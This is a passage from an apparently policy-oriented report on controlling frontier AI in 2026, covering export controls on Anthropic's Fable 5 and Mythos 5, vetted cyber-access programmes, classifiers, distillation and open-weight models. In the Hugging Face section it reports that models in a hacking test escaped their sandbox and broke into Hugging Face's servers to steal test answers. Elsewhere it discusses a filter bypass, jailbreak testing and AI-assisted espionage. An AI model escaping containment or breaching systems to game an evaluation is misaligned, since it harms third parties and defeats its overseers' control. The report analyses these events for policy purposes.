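Amodei's denial is compatible with the New York Times report, because these measures would hold back Chinese rivals without banning open weights. All three could also benefit Anthropic commercially. The testing rule would apply to everyone, but even it might affect open developers more. If testers found that a hosted model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer could add a filter and still sell access. An open developer might have to keep the weights private, since users could remove any safeguard. However, Amodei spoke favourably of industry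 proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities.

Anthropic has also supported rules that would impose costs on itself. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic only wants to burden its competitors, though a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

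OpenAI's position is less clear. The Decoder contrasted its signature on the letter with reports of its lobbying. OpenAI publishes open models of its own, and a spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company wants a national framework for open and closed models but hasn't explained how it would work for open ones. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he had not discussed banning Chinese models with the administration. The letter's signatories opposed "premature" restrictions and accepted legal action against unlawful copying, so a company could sign it and still want measures against particular Chinese developers.

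Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. He seems right about the companies, but we can't tell from their motives which restrictions would make anyone safer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The letter's signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. They had a good example in the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July, the day of K3's release.

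According to OpenAI (2026), the attack began during the company's test of how well several models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and they were supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their programming tools and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its servers to steal them.

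Hugging Face didn't yet know who the attacker was. In its investigation, it first tried Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Fortune (2026) reports. It ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the attack data and the stolen passwords inside the company, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) points out.

This shows that a defender can need a model that will handle attack code and run privately, but not that everyone else should be able to download the same model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it might have been able to do the analysis with a closed model, though the data would then have left its systems. A small company may find it harder to get approval in time. Hugging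 Face said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready before an attack.

Amodei doubts the letter's broader claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The Hugging Face case can't settle this, because it involved one well-equipped company responding to one attack. It is even less informative about biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have a large advantage. Amodei wants testing before release to answer such questions, but tests mostly measure what a model can do. Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on how quickly defenders adopt the model and fix the weaknesses it finds, which nobody can observe before release.

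### What the opposition says about enforcement

The events of 2024 and 2026 suggest that developers can make broad restrictions politically difficult. That helps explain why governments haven't adopted them, but it doesn't show whether governments could enforce them.

How strongly developers oppose a restriction doesn't always match how hard it is to enforce. Bans on tools for sexual deepfakes met little opposition from developers, yet officials have no good way to find the copies on people's own computers. SB 1047 met fierce opposition, although California could easily have identified the developers it covered. People also object to limits on closed models. Security executives protested when the June order cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, but the order still took effect.

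Opposition can make a rule harder to enforce if skilled people help others get round it, as PGP's supporters did when they printed its source code. It is hard to know how many people would help others get round a ban on Kimi K3, because the United States never imposed a broad one. Most of the known opponents in 2026 were established companies that would probably have obeyed a ban. Their alarm suggests that they expected a ban to affect them, and so to be at least partly enforceable.

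## Why are closed frontier models considered easier to control?

A US ban on Kimi K3 would work only if many separate hosts and businesses obeyed it. Limits on a closed model depend mainly on its developer. The argument that this makes closed models easier to control runs as follows:

1. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, so officials know whom to contact.
2. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run.
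3. Customers need an account, and most have to give payment details.
4. Each request passes through the provider's machines, where software or staff can examine it.
5. The provider can therefore refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, and customers have no copy to fall back on.

The clearest evidence is for the claim that a developer can withdraw a closed model centrally, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order. The rest of the argument is mostly right but has some gaps.

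### Gaps in the argument

Few companies develop frontier models, but that number could change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Two months later, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The US government also has no more authority over a Chinese developer's closed models than over its open ones.

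A closed model's servers are easier to locate. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, customers could use Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An official who wanted to stop all access would have had to deal with four American companies. This holds only as long as nobody steals the weights.

Providers often don't know who is behind an account. The June order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it cut off everyone. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Criminals can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key and used it for about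 three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is a kind of password that lets a program send requests on a customer's account, so the account details would have identified the key's owner, not the attackers.

A company may also see a request without knowing its purpose. A security team checking its own server and an attacker checking someone else's may send the same words. To tell them apart, companies can examine the request more closely or find out more about the sender, and Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

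### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public because it worried that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). In later testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write code exploiting a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Organisations usually take much longer to install a fix, so an attacker with the model could strike while most were still exposed.

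Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

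A week later Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had filters on dangerous subjects, while the version for Glasswing partners, Mythos 5, had the hacking filters removed. The company has kept this arrangement for later versions while letting more people apply for the restricted one. According to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026), in August it began offering Mythos 5 scans to corporate security teams, with mandatory human review of the results.

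In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme to form an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", and that vetted security professionals meet fewer blocks. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and is open to individual researchers. Red Team Access covers simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the highest level. Identity checks and security requirements get stricter at each level, and all users must let Anthropic retain their data. Defense Access users must also switch from API keys to a phishing-resistant login method by 15 December,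 which should make it harder to do what the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

### OpenAI's programme

SecurityBrief reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Only users at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Applicants fill in a form about their organisation and intended use, and their answers become part of the contract.

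OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI divided its Daybreak security project into Blue and Red levels in August. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale for hacking ability. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to defensive uses and planned to open its stronger functions in stages through Daybreak.

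GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, followed on 5 November. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI first offered it to a small group of approved customers and said other Daybreak Red customers would get it later. The table compares it with Anthropic's current restricted model, using the Korean summary and two entries in the software directory TrustList, *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

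| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | Mythos 5.2, released 9 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, released 5 November 2026 |
| Route to access | A verification programme for security or life sciences, or Anthropic's code-scanning product for large customers | Daybreak Red membership plus separate approval for this model |
| Login rules | For Defense Access, phishing-resistant login and no API keys from 15 December | Single sign-on and multi-factor login |
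| Price per million tokens | $8 for input, $40 for output | $20 for input, $100 for output |

Both companies now decide how much hacking help to give a customer based on the customer's identity. This is hard to do with open weights because an approved user could share the model file, while an approved Mythos customer can share only the model's answers or a login that Anthropic can cancel.

### Did the head start help defenders?

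Vetted access is meant to give defenders time before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that some of the organisations with early access verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, a job the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

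Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the bottleneck. It forecast that other companies could have Mythos-level models between December 2026 and June 2027 and might release them without safeguards. Restricting Mythos probably delayed attackers' access, but defenders have not been able to use all of that time.

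### Filters, records and regional bans

Most people use the public models, so the safeguards on those models matter more than the vetting. Fable 5 launched with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In tests where the classifiers blocked flagged requests outright, Fable made no progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers.

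A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, works on many different requests. Outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and did not find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to use that it can catch the people using them before they do much harm.

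That plan depends on keeping records, because investigators may need to connect requests that a classifier examined separately. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. OpenAI may withhold its most permissive security tools from customers whose data it doesn't keep, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

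Providers also refuse customers based on location. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its own service in China. A provider can compare a customer's stated country with the location of their internet connection and payment card, but a Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore could pass these checks without lying. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. Enforcing that rule requires accurate company records and customers that are real companies using their own names, and spies are unlikely to sign up that way.

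### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the same month, Anthropic noticed a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a group working for the Chinese state. The group had evidently gained access despite the ban on customers in China.

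The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting through the data it took. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this a day later.) Claude also slowed the hackers down by sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret.

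Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company's staff worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as they found them, and warned victims and the authorities. If the hackers had used a private copy of an open model, the victims might have learned of the break-ins much later or never.

But the hackers had already stolen data by then. Closing their accounts ended their use of Claude but not their access to the networks they had broken into, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed some of that access to other teams. Their hacking tools were mostly free, open-source programs, so the group could have continued with a different model. Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which can see only what people do with Claude and did not name the victims.

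Cases since then have followed a similar pattern. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 misuse report found that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. In one break-in at a software company, the attack went from first access to large-scale data theft in only hours. A provider that needs days to understand an operation can't prevent a theft like that, though it can stop the same accounts from attacking the next victim.

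The misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and contains no hacking cases involving Fable or Mythos-class models. Stricter filters and vetting may be the reason. But the evidence is limited because Fable had been public for less than three months, with an interruption in June, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### What the controls cost

Filters catch many people who mean no harm. Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the true figure was 4%, and that one session in 10,000 was malicious and always caught. Of every 400 sessions flagged, 399 would be harmless. The real share of malicious sessions isn't public, but it would have to be far higher than one in 10,000 for most flagged sessions to be malicious.

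The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Someone drafting contracts may never trigger a classifier, but a biologist would have triggered them constantly at launch, when Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. Security workers have the same problem. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. Vetted access solves this for those who can get it, but a freelancer who tests clients' defences by attacking them can't apply as an individual for the level that covers such work.

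Customers also give up privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the verification programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its filters. Ordinary business customers of Fable also have to accept the 30-day records. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data, will log every time an employee looks at it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These safeguards may not be enough for a hospital that keeps its patient records in-house. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that governments could see records kept for safety.

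The controls also give a few companies a great deal of power over everyone else's security. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, and some of the world's largest companies were among the first. A small bank had to wait while JPMorganChase was already searching its own software for flaws. The US government also influences these decisions. Anthropic consulted it when planning to expand access to Mythos, and HSF Kramer cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a smaller group first.

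Toh and Jain propose that regulators, rather than developers, decide who can use AI systems. Regulators such as national AI safety institutes would sort the systems into three tiers. Anyone could download the weakest, researchers and businesses would register to use the middle tier, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest, with their activity recorded. This would make it harder for a company to favour its own partners. But if an American agency decided who could use American models, businesses in other countries would still depend on the US government for access.

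## What happened when the United States put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

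### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the public Fable and the restricted Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House. A series of tense calls followed between Dario Amodei and senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

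Lutnick's "is informed" letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. After that, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. US export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so a French engineer with a green card could keep working with the models, but one with a temporary visa could not without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

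Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, and billing addresses don't show citizenship. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, while its older models kept working.

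Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. Among other things, they asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

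The department first eased the controls on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable. The department could write a list for Mythos because Anthropic already knew who its users were, but no equivalent list existed for Fable's much larger user base. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

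### What Anthropic agreed to

According to DW, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic will tell officials about serious ways of bypassing the safeguards, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

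Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The order may also influence companies that never received one. At a House committee hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary model reviews in the president's June executive order. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may feel it has to accept a review.

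### How serious was the bypass?

The government said it had seen a dangerous failure of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. A senior White House official told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

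Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report and acknowledged that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

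Amazon's demonstration therefore posed little marginal risk, since it added almost nothing to what people could already do. But the bypass could still have been dangerous. The demonstration used easy flaws, so it didn't show how well a bypassed Fable could find and exploit difficult ones, which is the ability that made Mythos worth restricting.

Anthropic responds that its filters have a safety margin. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, such as routine searches for bugs, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach the dangerous abilities. By this account, the Amazon researchers got slightly past the filters but did not reach those abilities. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

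Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call from Jassy. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and named CAISI as the body that does such work. If CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, the department's reason for acting so quickly is less clear.

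Nearly 80 security executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They wrote that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Many of them used such tools in their work, so they too had an interest in the outcome, but they were well placed to judge whether the demonstration was unusual.

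Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by publicising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand".

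### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only if the item is subject to its rules and the transfer counts as an export, and both conditions were in doubt.

The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights plausibly qualify, and the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule included a control on them. But Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also notes that Lutnick didn't identify any item that Fable or Mythos was needed to develop, produce or use.

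If the models are controlled, Anthropic could export them by sending them abroad or through a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Releasing technology means revealing it. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that a brief look at an item doesn't necessarily reveal the technology inside it, and that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

| What happens | Is it an export? |
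|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a server in London | Yes, if the weights are controlled |
| A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa examines the weights in San Francisco | Yes, a deemed export, if the weights are controlled |
| A customer in Toronto sends Fable a question and gets an answer | Probably not, on the department's traditional view |
| A Canadian visitor to San Francisco does the same | Probably not, for the same reason |
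| The answer contains technical information that is itself controlled | Arguably yes, but only for that answer |

The third and fourth rows describe almost everyone the order affected. These users send text to Anthropic's servers and receive text in return, but never see the weights, the source code or the model's design. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that those opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

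The department could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can still obtain much of the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects officials to make this argument and answers it with the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code, the form it runs. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult. But the definition of a deemed export still excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstructing a program doesn't make access to object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model's answers a release.

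This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, so the department could say that the danger is real. But distillation takes an enormous number of requests. The risk might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of them, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian programmer asking about a bug.

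Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, shown in the last row of the table. If Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might count as technology, and Anthropic would certainly have revealed it to the customer. This theory would avoid the argument over weights, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, so the legal question would again depend on the dispute over Amazon's findings.

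The powers that Lutnick cited also fit the order badly. One regulation lets the department require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks Fable's reported abilities give some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law requires consultation with other agencies and public notice, and the four House members asked whether the department had followed those steps. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said this kind of letter did not need one.

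Sanctions law might have been a more natural tool than export controls for restricting a service, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and Legion argues that these include Fable's answers. Publishing the weights would probably have strengthened Anthropic's position under export law, because the rules exempt most published software.

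### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, used Fable to build its products. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority and that losing Fable had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

The government withdrew the order a week later, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. A judge may decide that nothing is left to rule on, much as rule changes cut short the encryption cases of the 1990s. Legion could respond that courts sometimes hear challenges to withdrawn measures if officials remain free to repeat them, and Lutnick expressly kept that option.

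Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items when their use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about chips. A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in another country, and the department doesn't treat providing cloud computing as an export. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) similarly said that existing law doesn't explicitly address remote access.

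Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the department lacked the power it used, since the House would hardly have needed to authorise the regulation of remote access if officials could already do it. The inference is reasonable but weak in court, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power. The bill would extend controls to the remote use of items subject to export rules, but the department would still have to show that a model is such an item and that the danger justified including every foreigner.

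The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging senators to pass it, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November the Commerce Department restricted some remote access without the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to the physical chips, which clearly fall under export law, so it doesn't settle whether a customer's conversation with Fable is an export.

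### How allies reacted

The order treated Britain and France the same way as China. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models' safety, was among the users who lost access. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a "foreign government" had switched off a model that British companies were testing and British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that officials would sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

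A week before the order, the US government had tried to protect itself from the same danger. A presidential memorandum, described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments that use American models have no comparable protection from Washington.

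Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where a model is made can withdraw it within days, even from allies. They don't think this is an emergency yet, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. Few countries could respond by building their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend combining measures such as negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation, and open-weight models as a backup.

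A downloaded model is a backup that no foreign official can switch off, but it has drawbacks. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, notes that Western companies using them risk damage to their reputations and a future American ban. They may also be less capable. In the July tests by British and American government researchers, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. A security team that relied on K3 to check its defences might miss weaknesses that a closed model would find.

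Kahn reports that many more American companies were also discussing open models after the shutdown. If they and foreign governments adopt these models, controls on closed models will have pushed some users towards models that nobody can withdraw. So far, most of the evidence is statements by politicians and executives. It doesn't show how many customers changed models because of the order, and Europeans were already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology. A company can also keep an open model as a backup while still using Claude every day.

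### Whom the order could and couldn't reach

A single letter ended access to Fable worldwide the same evening, even though its legal basis was doubtful and Anthropic disagreed with it. A similar letter could not have recalled the copies of Kimi K2.7, a model that had passed the same tests as Fable in Anthropic's comparison.

That comparison also shows that the order could not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from repeating what the Amazon researchers did, because the service could have used K2.7 or one of several hosted models that the government did not restrict. The order did keep such a service from looking for a more serious bypass of Fable for 18 days, and Anthropic used that time to improve its filters. Defenders in the United States and allied countries also lost access to the model for those 18 days.

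The government could separate trusted users from everyone else only for Mythos, because Anthropic had vetted them in advance. To do the same for Fable, a provider would need to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's new privacy policy lets it collect citizenship data, but a foreign spy using a stolen American account would still look like a customer allowed to keep access.

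## How do capabilities escape from closed models, and how soon do open models catch up?

A developer that doesn't release a model's weights can still lose control over who has the model's capabilities. Outsiders can use the model through somebody else's account, train their own model on its answers, or steal the weights. A rival can also develop the same capabilities through its own research, which the first developer's security can't prevent.

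False-name accounts are the easiest of these to get. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers in China, but resellers hold large numbers of accounts and sell access to people who couldn't open one themselves. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The network replaced accounts that Anthropic closed, and it mixed suspicious requests with ordinary customers' requests to make detection harder.

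Buyers of this access still get the model with its filters on, and they lose access if the provider catches the reseller. They have to copy the model to keep any of its capabilities permanently.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers use one model, the teacher, to produce training material for another, the student. They send the teacher a large number of questions, collect the answers and throw out the bad ones, for instance by running each piece of code to see whether it works. Then they fine-tune the student on the rest. For each answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

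loss = −[ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … ]

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next word, given the question and the words so far. A word assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.9 adds only 0.11. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all the words it didn't choose. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the chosen words, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning behind them. They therefore learn less from each answer, and only about the subjects they ask about. They can also have the teacher grade several of the student's answers, then train the student towards the better ones.

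Developers routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about companies that covertly distil a competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts. Alibaba has faced similar accusations.

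Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the requests it received. It said it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check that work. The evidence is weaker on what happened to the answers, because Anthropic can't see them after they leave its servers.

The accused companies have said little. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek responded to earlier suspicions about its use of OpenAI's models, writing that its training text included web pages with answers from those models but that it had not added them deliberately. A Moonshot executive denied that the company had covertly trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and Z.ai did not respond to a request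 for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A resemblance between two models' answers is weak evidence of distillation, because the web is full of text that chatbots wrote, and any model trained on it will resemble them in some ways.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation can't account for most of what a model like Kimi K3 knows. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many. These exchanges would matter mainly late in training, when fairly few good examples can teach a model to write working code or use tools.

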